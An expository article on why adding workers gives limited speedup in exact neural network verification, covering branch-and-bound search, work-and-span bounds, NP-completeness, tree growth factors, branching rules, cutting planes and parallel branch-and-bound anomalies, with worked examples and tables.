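# Limits on parallel speedup in exact neural network verification

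## How complete verifiers search, and how parallel speed is measured

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves properties of a trained network for every input in a given region, whereas testing checks only selected inputs. A typical property is robustness, which means that an image classifier keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than some small amount ε. Other properties concern control. For example, the ACAS Xu networks, which issue collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft, should give sensible advice for every position and speed of an intruding plane. Given enough time and memory, a complete verifier always either proves such a property or finds an input that violates it. An incomplete verifier runs faster but may stop without an answer.

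Complete verification takes a lot of computation (the problem is NP-complete for the most common kind of network), and an obvious remedy is to spread the search over many processors. How much this can help depends on how the search works and how speed is measured.

### The query and the linear relaxation

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a property of the output. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) convert all such queries to one standard form by appending layers to the network until its output is a single number that is positive exactly where the property holds. The verifier then needs only the sign of the smallest output over the region. If the minimum is positive, the property is true, and the result is labeled UNSAT in the literature because no violating input exists. If some input gives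 an output of zero or less, the property is false (SAT) and that input is a counterexample.

The activation function makes the minimum hard to find. Most of this work concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The input z is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. If z stays positive or stays negative throughout the region, the neuron is linear there, because it outputs either z itself or a constant zero. A neuron is unstable if z has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero, so that neither case holds throughout. Without unstable neurons, the whole network would be one linear function on the region, and minimising it over a box of inputs would be trivial.

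Verifiers therefore replace each unstable ReLU with a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose its graph between l and u. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, composes these lines from the output back to the input to get a linear function of the inputs that bounds the true output from below. Its successor, α-CROWN, also tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The resulting lower bound never exceeds the true minimum, but it may be too far below it to settle the query.

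### A search tree worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2.5 − a − b.

The property is y > 0. It is true because a + b never exceeds 2, so y never falls below 0.5. But a verifier has to prove this from bounds.

Interval arithmetic gives the bound that takes the least computation. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and y ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The linear relaxation gives a tighter bound. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. When we add them, x₂ cancels, leaving a + b ≤ x₁ + 2 and hence y ≥ 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it lets a and b reach their maxima at the same time, which no input can achieve. The tighter bound is still negative, so either the property is false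 or the lines are too loose to prove it.

The verifier then uses branch-and-bound. It splits the query into subproblems, bounds each one, closes those that the bound settles and splits the rest again. Before each split it has to choose a neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bases this choice on the input point where the linear bound is lowest. To find that point, the method sets each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its upper limit and every other coordinate to its lower limit. For the bound 0.5 − x₁ this gives (1, −1). The network outputs 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 there, so the apparent violation is spurious. At the same point, the upper line for a is at 1 while a is 0, so the relaxation of a is loose, whereas the line for b is exact. The rule favours the neuron whose error contributes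 most to the spurious violation, so it selects a.

| Subproblem | Lower bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5 | undecided, split a |
| a inactive (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0) | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≥ 0.5 | closed |
| a active (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0) | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5 | undecided, split b |
| a active, b inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 | closed |
| a active, b active | 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5 | closed |

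Fixing a in its inactive state removes it from the output and raises the lower bound to 0.5. Fixing a in its active state makes it exactly x₁ + x₂ but leaves the lower bound at −0.5, now at (1, 1), where the line for b is too high by 1. So the verifier splits b as well, and both resulting subproblems have positive lower bounds. Every leaf of the tree now has a positive bound, and the leaves together cover the whole input region, so the property is proved.

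One of the root's two children was no easier than the root itself. This also happens beyond this small example. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) found that for many possible splits, at least one child takes about as long as the original problem, or longer.

Some queries do not need a tree. Bunel and colleagues illustrate their formalism with another two-neuron network, y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property y > −5. Interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −8. The linear relaxation gives y ≥ −4, which is the true minimum, and proves the property at the root. (The paper prints −3, which does not follow from its equations.) Trees for image classifiers are larger. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the trees that the verifier α,β-CROWN built for five networks in *Mining Verdict Boundaries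 for Neural Network Verification*, and list tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems.

### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

A verifier can also prove the same example by splitting the input region. If it splits the range of x₁ at 0, the unstable neurons on the left half have l = −2 and u = 1, their upper lines drop, and the bound becomes 1.17. The right half gives −0.17 and needs another split, at 0.5, after which the two pieces give 0.7 and 0.1. This again takes five subproblems, but both neurons remain unstable in all five. The proof succeeds only because narrower ranges bring the upper lines closer to the ReLU.

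Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error. It also limits the depth of the tree to the number of unstable neurons, because once every unstable neuron on a path has a fixed state, the network is linear on the remaining region and a linear program can solve the subproblem exactly. Input splitting has no such limit, since a range can always be halved again, though it tends to work quickly when there are few inputs. Wu and colleagues report that it does reasonably well on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only a handful of inputs, but scales badly on perception networks with hundreds or thousands, where narrowing one input fixes the state of hardly any ReLUs. The defaults of Marabou, a verifier developed by Stanford, the Hebrew University and others, reflect this. Its parallel mode splits inputs only when there are ten or fewer (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*).

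The neuron split x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts the input box along a diagonal, but plain bound propagation works on the box and ignores the cut. That was enough in this example but is not in general, so β-CROWN attaches a multiplier β to each split condition and optimises these multipliers together with the slopes α (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

Verifiers from quite different traditions fit this scheme. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic reasoning to look for an assignment of values to all neurons that forms a counterexample. Reluplex, an early SMT solver, repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time and splits a neuron into its two states when repairs keep failing. It closes a subproblem when even the relaxed linear constraints have no solution. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encoding gives each unstable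 neuron a binary variable δ, 0 for inactive and 1 for active, and an off-the-shelf optimiser runs its own branch-and-bound over these variables. Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use passes through the network like those in the table instead of solving a linear program at each node. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and another SMT tool, Planet, are special cases of branch-and-bound that differ in their bounds, splits and order of subproblems. Modern tools combine these approaches. Marabou 2.0, for example, runs a CROWN-style analysis at each state of an SMT search and can also hand the whole query to a MILP optimiser.

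### Three kinds of worker

When a verifier splits a query, the two resulting subproblems can be solved independently, which makes parallel search possible. Here, a worker is any unit that processes one subproblem at a time. Workers take three forms.

The simplest worker is a CPU core. Wu and colleagues keep the open subproblems in a queue, and an idle core takes the next one and runs a complete solver on it. Such a subproblem may contain a large search tree of its own. Wu and colleagues also tried cloud processes, which do the same job on rented machines. This allows many more workers than one computer has cores, but subproblems and results must be sent over a network.

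On a GPU, the worker is one slot in a batch. The verifier stacks the numbers that describe many subproblems into large matrices and bounds all the subproblems in a single pass. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that auto_LiRPA, the library beneath α,β-CROWN, can process batches of up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems, though GPU memory limits how many fit. Each slot performs only one bounding step for one node of the tree, and all slots start and finish the pass together. A subproblem on a CPU core may involve minutes of search, while one in a GPU slot is a small part of one matrix multiplication, so raw worker counts on the two kinds of machine are hard to compare.

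### Work, span and two bounds on time

Let T(P) be the running time with P workers. The speedup is T(1)/T(P), and the efficiency is the speedup divided by P. If a query takes one worker 1,000 seconds and 16 workers 100 seconds, the speedup is 10 and the efficiency is 62.5%. The other 37.5% of the workers' time went to waiting or to work that a single worker would not have done.

The possible speedup depends on two properties of the search. The work W is the total number of steps, and the span D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. If we count each subproblem in a search tree as one step, W is the number of nodes and D is the number of nodes on the longest path from the root to a leaf, because a subproblem does not exist until the verifier has bounded its parent and failed to close it. The tree above has W = 5 and D = 3. Two workers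 finish it in three steps, processing the root, then its two children, then the last two leaves. A third worker would never have anything to do, and the speedup cannot exceed W/D = 5/3.

The general lower bound on time follows directly. P workers complete at most P steps per unit of time, so T(P) ≥ W/P. The longest chain takes D units however many workers stand by, so T(P) ≥ D. Together,

T(P) ≥ max(W/P, D).

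The upper bound holds if no worker idles while a subproblem is open. The proof, as MIT (2024) teaches it in a course on performance engineering, sorts the units of time into two groups. In some units at least P subproblems are ready, so all the workers are busy and complete P steps between them. There can be at most W/P such units before the work runs out. In every other unit fewer than P subproblems are ready, and the workers process all of them. The longest chain still to be done must begin with a ready subproblem, so each of these units shortens it by one. It had length D at the start, and there can be at most D such units. Adding the two counts gives

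T(P) ≤ W/P + D.

Princeton's lecture notes *parallel schedules* give both bounds. The upper bound is never more than twice the lower one, so a scheduler that keeps workers busy comes within a factor of two of the best possible schedule. Keeping workers busy is harder on a search tree, because no worker knows the tree's shape in advance. *Space-Efficient Parallel Algorithms for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Pietracaprina, Pucci and colleagues, 2013) studies this case, in which p processors discover a tree of n nodes and height h as they go. Exploring the whole tree takes time at least of order n/p + h, and the paper's randomised algorithm achieves that order with high probability, using constant memory per processor.

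Suppose now that a query needs W = 10,000 steps and its longest path has D = 50. The bounds give the following.

| Workers P | Time, at least | Time, at most | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 9.5 to 10 | 95 to 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 67 to 100 | 67 to 100% |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 to 200 | 50 to 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 167 to 200 | 17 to 20% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 51 | 196 to 200 | about 2% |

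The speedup cannot exceed W/D = 200, a ratio that NYU course notes call the parallelism of a computation. Adding workers reduces the running time reasonably efficiently up to about 100 workers, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves at most ten of sixty units of time.

The ceiling depends much more on the tree's shape than on its size. If both children of every split stay open until the last level, a tree of about 10,000 nodes is 14 levels deep and the ceiling is near 700. If every split immediately closes one child and leaves the other open, a tree with D levels has 2D − 1 nodes, and no number of workers can double the speed. The five-node tree has this lopsided shape.

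These figures assume that every step takes the same time, that moving a subproblem takes no time, and that the tree is the same for any number of workers. The last assumption holds for a true property if each split depends only on the subproblem being split, because the verifier must then close every leaf, in any order. If the property is false, the search ends at the first counterexample, so W depends on the order in which the verifier processes subproblems.

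Amdahl's law, which goes back to *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), is an older and cruder form of the same limit. It divides a program into a fraction s that only one processor can execute and a remainder that divides perfectly among workers. The speedup with P workers is then 1/(s + (1 − s)/P), which approaches 1/s as P grows. If loading the network, simplifying the query and bounding the root take 5% of a verifier's single-worker time and nothing else can run meanwhile, the speedup stays below 20. The law needs only one measured number, but it assumes that the rest of the work divides perfectly, which is not true of a search tree.

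### The same query faster, or a larger query in the same time

So far we have discussed strong scaling, which is how much faster a fixed query finishes as workers are added. Weak scaling is how much larger a query the added workers can finish in a fixed time. A machine that does poorly on strong scaling may do very well on weak scaling, and vice versa.

With 100 workers, efficiency on the query with W = 10,000 and D = 50 may be as low as 67%. On a tree of 1,000,000 subproblems whose longest path has 100, the bounds put the same workers' running time between 10,000 and 10,100 units, so their efficiency is at least 99%. The larger tree has far more work per level, so workers seldom wait.

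The hundredfold growth in the second result is in the number of subproblems, not the size of the network. In many physical simulations, the user chooses the amount of work, for instance by refining a grid, and a hundred times the computing gives a predictable gain in resolution. A verifier's user chooses a network and a property, and the bounds and splits then determine the size of the tree. How much larger a network the extra capacity can handle depends on how many subproblems each additional unstable neuron adds, which neither speedup nor efficiency measures.

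## Exponential growth of subproblems against linear gains from workers

A verifier's capacity grows at best in proportion to its number of workers, but the number of subproblems can double with every unstable neuron. Complexity theory describes the consequences in the worst case. For a particular family of queries, a short formula gives the number of extra neurons that a given number of workers can handle.

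### What NP-completeness rules out

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The question "does some input violate the property?" is in NP because a list of the active neurons can serve as the certificate. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the violating input. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, 2019) credit Katz and colleagues, the developers of Reluplex, with the 2017 proof that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every other problem in NP can therefore be rewritten, in polynomial time, as a verification query.

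The rewriting is possible because ReLUs can express logic. Take a formula with m true-or-false variables and n clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (a variable or its negation) to be true. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 per variable, with 1 − xᵢ as its negation. For a clause with literals p, q and r, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which reaches 1 only if p + q + r is at least 1. For each variable, two more ReLUs compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches ½ only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. Then let

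y = n + m/2 − (sum of the clause terms) − (sum of the variable terms).

The output y is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs encode an assignment that satisfies the formula. So the property y > 0 holds if and only if the formula has no solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore quickly decide whether the formula has a solution. Because that problem is NP-complete, the verifier would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

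Unless P = NP, polynomially many workers cannot decide all queries in polynomial time. Suppose Nᶜ workers could decide every query of size N in time Nᵏ, for some fixed c and k. A single worker could simulate them by carrying out one step for each in turn, and would finish in about Nᶜ⁺ᵏ steps. That is still polynomial, so P would equal NP, which few computer scientists believe.

This limit also applies to branch-and-bound. If each subproblem takes polynomial time, some queries must produce trees larger than any polynomial, whichever branching rule the verifier uses. Even the best possible splits would probably not prevent this. A finished tree is a proof that anyone can check node by node, so if every true property had a tree of polynomial size, every true property would have a short proof. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists also doubt.

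The theorem is consistent with a hundred workers being a hundred times faster on every query, and it does not identify which queries are hard. It also does not establish exponential growth, since a running time such as N^(log N) grows faster than every polynomial without being exponential.

Li and Wah's *Coping with Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (1986) is mainly about cases where adding processors gives surprising speedups or slowdowns, but its introduction calls parallel processing impractical for problems of exponential complexity, because in the worst case it takes exponentially many processors to finish in polynomial time. Exponentially many workers would be enough for neural network verification, since each could solve the linear program for one combination of neuron states. With 100 unstable neurons, this would take about 10³⁰ workers.

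Li and Wah recommend parallelism for problems that can be solved in polynomial time, whether always, on average or with good heuristics. By that standard, parallel verification is worthwhile only if typical queries are much easier than the worst ones. They also suggest approximation as an alternative. In their experiments on the vertex cover and knapsack problems, a linear loss of accuracy gave an exponential reduction in average running time. A complete verifier cannot approximate in this way, because it has to determine the sign of the minimum however close to zero that minimum is.

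### How many neurons a thousand workers buy

Suppose that in some family of queries the tree grows by a factor b for each additional unstable neuron, that one worker needs t seconds per subproblem, and that P workers share the subproblems perfectly. A query with u unstable neurons then takes

T = t · bᵘ / P.

To see what P workers buy, compare them with a single worker that handles u neurons in the same time. If the P workers handle u + Δ neurons, then t · bᵘ⁺ᐞ / P = t · bᵘ, with the exponent u + Δ on the left. Dividing by t · bᵘ leaves b raised to the power Δ equal to P, and hence

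Δ = log P / log b.

| Workers P | Extra neurons at b = 2 | At b = 1.1 | At b = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 24 | 231 |
| 100 | 7 | 48 | 463 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 72 | 694 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 145 | 1,388 |

The gain is a fixed number of neurons, regardless of the initial u. Each further doubling of the hardware adds one neuron at b = 2, about 7 at b = 1.1 and about 70 at b = 1.01. An operator with a thousand workers has to add another thousand to get this gain.

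These figures are a best case for hardware because they assume that P workers give a P-fold speedup. If the speedup is only S, then S replaces P in the formula, and S can never exceed W/D, the ratio of work to span. The formula also holds t constant, although bounding one subproblem usually takes longer on a larger network.

The growth factor b matters more than the number of unstable neurons. A query with 1,000 unstable neurons has about 21,000 subproblems at b = 1.01, which is routine for a GPU verifier, while a query with only 50 unstable neurons has about 10¹⁵ at b = 2.

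### What sets the growth factor

The two-neuron example from the previous section extends to a family of networks whose growth factor is easy to calculate. Because b now stands for the growth factor, the neurons are written here as r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each network has k copies of this pair, each copy with its own two inputs, and its output y is 2k + 0.5 minus the sum of all 2k neurons. In each copy r₁ + r₂ is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5 and the property y > 0 is true.

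At the root, the linear relaxation allows r₁ + r₂ to reach 3, so every copy contributes an error of 1. The error in a copy disappears once the verifier has fixed either neuron as inactive, or both as active. Since the margin is only 0.5, the verifier can close a subproblem only when no copy has any error left. Each copy therefore divides into three cases, and the tree has 3ᵏ leaves and 2 · 3ᵏ − 1 subproblems, whatever order the verifier takes the copies in. This gives the five-node tree from before for k = 1, and 118,097 subproblems for k = 10, where there are 20 unstable neurons. Two more neurons triple the number of leaves, so b = √3 ≈ 1.73, and a thousand workers can handle only about 12 more neurons, or six more copies, in the same time.

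If we raise the constant from 2k + 0.5 to 3k + 0.5, the root bound becomes positive and the tree has only one node, whatever the value of k. The neurons are the same and just as unstable, but b drops to 1 because the property holds by a wider margin.

A better relaxation has the same effect without changing the property. The inequality r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input, but a verifier that encloses each neuron in its own pair of lines cannot express it. If we add this inequality, called a multi-neuron relaxation, for each copy, the original query also closes at the root. In a real network, it is difficult to find which groups of neurons need such a relaxation, since computing them for all groups takes too long.

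The number of subproblems also depends on the kind of split. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, analyse a network that computes max(x, y) as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) for inputs between 0 and 1. The property is that the output never exceeds 1. Only the second neuron is unstable, so one neuron split should be enough. If the verifier instead halves the range of x n times, each time keeping the half next to 1, and leaves the range of y unchanged, the upper bound is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 1 for every n. Narrowing the range of y as well does not help as long as it still reaches 1, so the search never ends. A cut along the line y = x settles the query with two subproblems.

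### Tree sizes in practice

Real trees stay far below the upper bound of 2ᵘ subproblems. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. On one ACAS Xu query, Hjort and Rezine found that ReluVal, which halves input ranges, closed 621,592 subproblems, or about 1.045³⁰⁰. The α,β-CROWN trees that Ren and colleagues recorded were smaller still.

Most queries need little search. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the median number of branches with α,β-CROWN's standard branching rules ranged from 0 to 52 across four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. But on the CIFAR-10 Base network, the median was 52 and the mean was 63,474. A few hard queries account for nearly all the subproblems, and those are the queries for which people would want a thousand workers.

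Published averages also leave out the trees that never finished. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports average subproblem counts for queries that the verifier proved by branch-and-bound. With β-CROWN, the average was 63,810 on a small CIFAR network named CNN-A-Adv, but only 1,886 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 907 on TinyImageNet, whose networks have up to 31.6 million parameters. Each bounding pass takes longer on a large network, so only small trees finish before the time limit, and the lower averages don't show that larger networks have smaller trees. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN proved 119 properties, although as many as 168 might be true, and nobody knows how large the missing trees are.

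None of these counts measures b. Measuring it requires comparing tree sizes across a family of queries that differ in little except the number of unstable neurons. Real trees are small enough to show that b is usually well below 2 on the queries that verifiers solve, but they do not show that b is close to 1 on the queries that verifiers fail to solve.

### Removing subproblems instead of adding workers

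Cutting ten levels off a full binary tree reduces its size by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which gives about the same speedup as a thousand perfectly efficient workers. Lowering b helps even more, because the advantage grows with the number of unstable neurons. Reducing b from 1.1 to 1.09 shrinks a tree with 500 unstable neurons by a factor of 96 and one with 1,000 by a factor of more than 9,000, while a thousand workers speed up either search by a factor of at most 1,000.

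Much of the recent work on reducing the number of subproblems concerns the choice of neuron to split. Li and colleagues compare their rule with two that α,β-CROWN already offers, BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR uses available bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB uses such estimates to make a shortlist of splits, then tries each one. Li and colleagues' rule weights each neuron's error by the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. It ignores errors of the lower line because the verifier can already reduce those by tuning the slope α.

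On CIFAR-10 Deep, the new rule reduced the mean number of branches from BaBSR's 1,699 to 8. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the mean rose from 33,533 to 52,884, even though the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the queries. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to a few outliers with very large trees. FSB had the lowest mean on all four networks, but it required more computation per split.

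Poor splits can add more subproblems than extra workers can offset. When Li and colleagues replaced the bound's coefficients in their score with ordinary gradients of the network, the mean number of branches on CIFAR-10 Deep rose from 8 to 310,939. This is an almost 39,000-fold increase, equivalent to about 15 extra levels of a binary tree.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, by Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), extends the trial approach of FSB. Near the top of the tree, where a poor choice adds the most computation, the verifier simulates splits two levels deep for a shortlist of 10 or 15 neurons. In Marabou, it scores each candidate by how many other neurons the split stabilises. If p neurons become stable in one child and q in the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). This formula penalises the lopsided splits that leave one child as hard as its parent. A split that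 stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five on each side scores 2.3.

The results give running times and numbers of solved queries, but not numbers of subproblems. With lookahead added to BaBSR, Marabou solved 47 of the 235 queries in one benchmark, up from 30. On one hard query, lookahead cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds. The gains over FSB in α,β-CROWN were smaller. On the four networks where both rules proved the same number of properties by branch-and-bound, lookahead cut the average time by 16 to 22%, whereas adding a second, perfectly efficient worker would halve it.

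### Cuts learned from closed subproblems

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation but none of the network's real behaviour. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, gets its cuts from a general mixed-integer optimiser, which limits it to small networks. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the optimiser could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds. Their method, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search tree.

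The small example shows how. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be 1 if r₁ and r₂ are active and 0 if they are inactive. The verifier closed the subproblem with r₁ active and r₂ inactive, so no counterexample has that combination, and every counterexample must satisfy δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0. In general, if the verifier closes a subproblem with a set A of neurons fixed as active and a set B fixed as inactive, the cut is

(sum of δ over A) − (sum of δ over B) ≤ |A| − 1.

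This cut does not help in the tree that produced it, because every other leaf has either r₁ inactive or r₂ active and so already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the neurons that contributed least to the bound and bounding the subproblem again with the rest. Here it can drop r₁, because the lower bound on y is still 0.5 when only r₂ is fixed as inactive. The shorter cut is δ₂ = 1, which means that a counterexample must have r₂ active. A verifier that starts with this cut needs only one split, on r₁, and its tree has three subproblems instead of five.

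A cut that involves m of the u unstable neurons excludes 2ᵘ⁻ᵐ of their 2ᵘ combinations of states, so removing a neuron from a cut doubles the number it excludes. BICCOS therefore explores the tree level by level, starting near the root, where subproblems have few fixed neurons and so produce short cuts. It can also grow several shallow trees with different splits before the main search and use the cuts from each tree in all the others. The cuts found so far affect every later bound, so the size of the tree depends on the search order even when the property is true.

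On CNN-A-Adv, the default version of BICCOS, which also uses the optimiser's cuts where the network is small enough, needed an average of 9,903 subproblems, compared with 28,559 for GCP-CROWN and 63,810 for β-CROWN. On the large TinyImageNet networks, the average hardly changed, falling from 907 to 874, although the number of proved properties rose from 135 to 140. On CNN-A-Mix-4, another small CIFAR network, the average rose from 1,566 to 10,060. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on some models. A simpler possible explanation is that BICCOS proved 56% of the properties there, compared with 51% for β-CROWN. If each average covers only the properties that method proved, the additional hard queries raise the average for BICCOS.

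### Fewer subproblems at a higher price each

Hjort and Rezine obtain the largest reductions on single queries. Their tool, DCut, splits the input region along the hyperplane where a chosen neuron changes state, as in the max(x, y) example. Bound propagation needs a box-shaped region, so DCut rotates the coordinates until the cut is parallel to an axis, then solves a linear program over the inputs to find the new ranges. In deeper layers, DCut has only linear bounds on the neuron, so it may also need a third subproblem for the zone where the neuron's state remains uncertain.

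The table converts each reduction factor into levels of a binary tree by taking its base-2 logarithm. The factor is also the number of perfectly efficient workers that would give the same speedup if every subproblem took equally long. Each DCut row covers a single query and counts only closed subproblems. The other rows are means.

| Change | Benchmark | Before | After | Factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
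| New branching rule against BaBSR (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 212 | 7.7 |
| | CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| BICCOS against β-CROWN (Zhou and colleagues) | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 9,903 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 1,886 | 1,216 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 10,060 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| DCut against ReluVal (Hjort and Rezine) | ACAS Xu, property 1 | 621,592 | 17,532 | 35 | 5.1 |
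| | ACAS Xu, property 3 | 33,000 | 64 | 516 | 9.0 |

Only one row shows a gain close to ten levels, the equivalent of a thousand workers, and that row covers a single query chosen to illustrate the method. Typical gains on image networks are below three levels, and some are negative. A 6.4-fold improvement in a mean is still useful, but an eight-core workstation can in principle match it.

A smaller tree also does not always mean a shorter running time. DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu queries but was faster on only 11.58%, mainly because it solves linear programs at every split. In the formula for T, DCut reduces bᵘ but raises t. Such a method is faster only if the tree shrinks by a larger factor than the time per subproblem grows, which is more likely on hard queries. The same is true of BICCOS, whose multi-tree search adds 2 to 10 seconds and whose cut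 shortening adds another 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries.

Tighter relaxations involve the same trade-off. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, by Shmuel and Katz (2026), presents a method that computes multi-neuron bounds for only a few neurons to keep t low. It picks them with existing branching rules, on the grounds that a neuron worth splitting is one whose own pair of lines is too loose. In tests on MNIST networks, the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries and took 17% less time with the method than without it. Shmuel and Katz attribute such gains to a smaller search space, though neither figure measures how many levels of the tree were removed.

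In the formula, the gains from better algorithms and more workers multiply, since better algorithms reduce bᵘ and more workers raise P. On an actual tree, one gain can reduce the benefit of the other. Cutting the mean number of branches on CIFAR-10 Deep 212-fold, from 1,699 to 8, shortened the mean running time only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds, because a GPU can bound 1,699 subproblems in a few batches and much of the time is spent before any split. With a mean of 8 branches, most of a thousand workers would be idle.

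## Speedups above the number of workers, and slowdowns from adding them

Ten workers sometimes finish a search in less than a tenth of the time one worker needs, and adding an eleventh sometimes slows it down. Li and Wah call a speedup greater than the number of workers an acceleration anomaly and a slowdown caused by adding workers a detrimental anomaly. Trienekens's *Parallel Branch and Bound and Anomalies* instead uses "detrimental" for an ordinary speedup below the number of workers and "deceleration" for a real slowdown.

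If the work W were the same for any number of workers, the bound T(P) ≥ W/P would rule out acceleration anomalies. They can therefore occur only when the parallel search skips subproblems that the single worker processed. Parallel workers process subproblems in a different order, and the order affects which subproblems the search can skip.

### How one more worker can help or hurt without limit

*Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (Lai and Sahni, 1984) studies branch-and-bound for optimisation, where the goal is to find the solution with the lowest objective value. Each subproblem has a lower bound on the objective value of any solution inside it. Once the search has found a solution, it discards every subproblem whose bound is at least that solution's value. In each iteration, P workers each split one of the P open subproblems with the lowest bounds. Lai and Sahni counted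 iterations, so their results leave out the time workers spend communicating.

Their most extreme constructions give every unsolved subproblem a bound of exactly f*, the minimum objective value. The bounds then can't be used to rank the subproblems, so the workers may take them in any order.

Theorem 5 concerns speedups. Suppose the root has two children. The left leads into an arbitrarily large subtree, and the right leads straight to the optimal solution. A single worker that keeps choosing the left side may need any number of iterations. Two workers split both children in the second iteration, find the solution, and discard the left subtree because its bounds are no lower than f*. The speedup from adding the second worker therefore has no upper limit.

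Theorem 1 shows that adding a worker can also slow the search without limit. This time the root has three children, and we compare two workers with three. Two workers split the root in the first iteration and its left and middle children in the second. The search can then discard all but one of the resulting subproblems. Splitting that one in the third iteration leads to the optimal solution, and the search ends.

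Three workers split all three children in the second iteration. The right child produces three more subproblems with bound f*. If the workers take those next, the subproblem that leads to the solution is delayed. The right subtree may keep all three workers busy for any number of iterations.

Both constructions depend on subproblems that have a bound of f* but are not optimal solutions. Lai and Sahni's Theorems 2 and 6 assume there are none. Every subproblem with a bound below f* must be split, because no solution has a value low enough to discard it. Under the theorems' assumption, one worker splits only these subproblems, so if there are m of them, it needs m iterations. P workers must also split all m, so they need at least m/P iterations and their speedup is at most P (Theorem 6). They always take the subproblems with the lowest bounds, so each iteration splits at least one of the m.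 They therefore need at most m iterations and are never slower than one worker (Theorem 2).

These guarantees apply only to comparisons with a single worker. Under the same condition, the construction for Theorem 7 takes 13 iterations with two workers and 6 with four, so doubling the workers more than doubles the speed. Theorem 4 covers some cases where the number of workers less than doubles, such as going from four to five. Even if all bounds differ, adding the fifth worker can increase the number of iterations by a quarter.

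### How much work the extra workers must avoid

Near the root there are too few subproblems for all the workers, so some are idle. To reach a speedup above P, the parallel search has to skip enough subproblems to make up for this idle time. Quinn and Deo (1986), in *An Upper Bound for the Speedup of Parallel Best-Bound Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, derive a limit on speedup that can be computed from a run with one worker.

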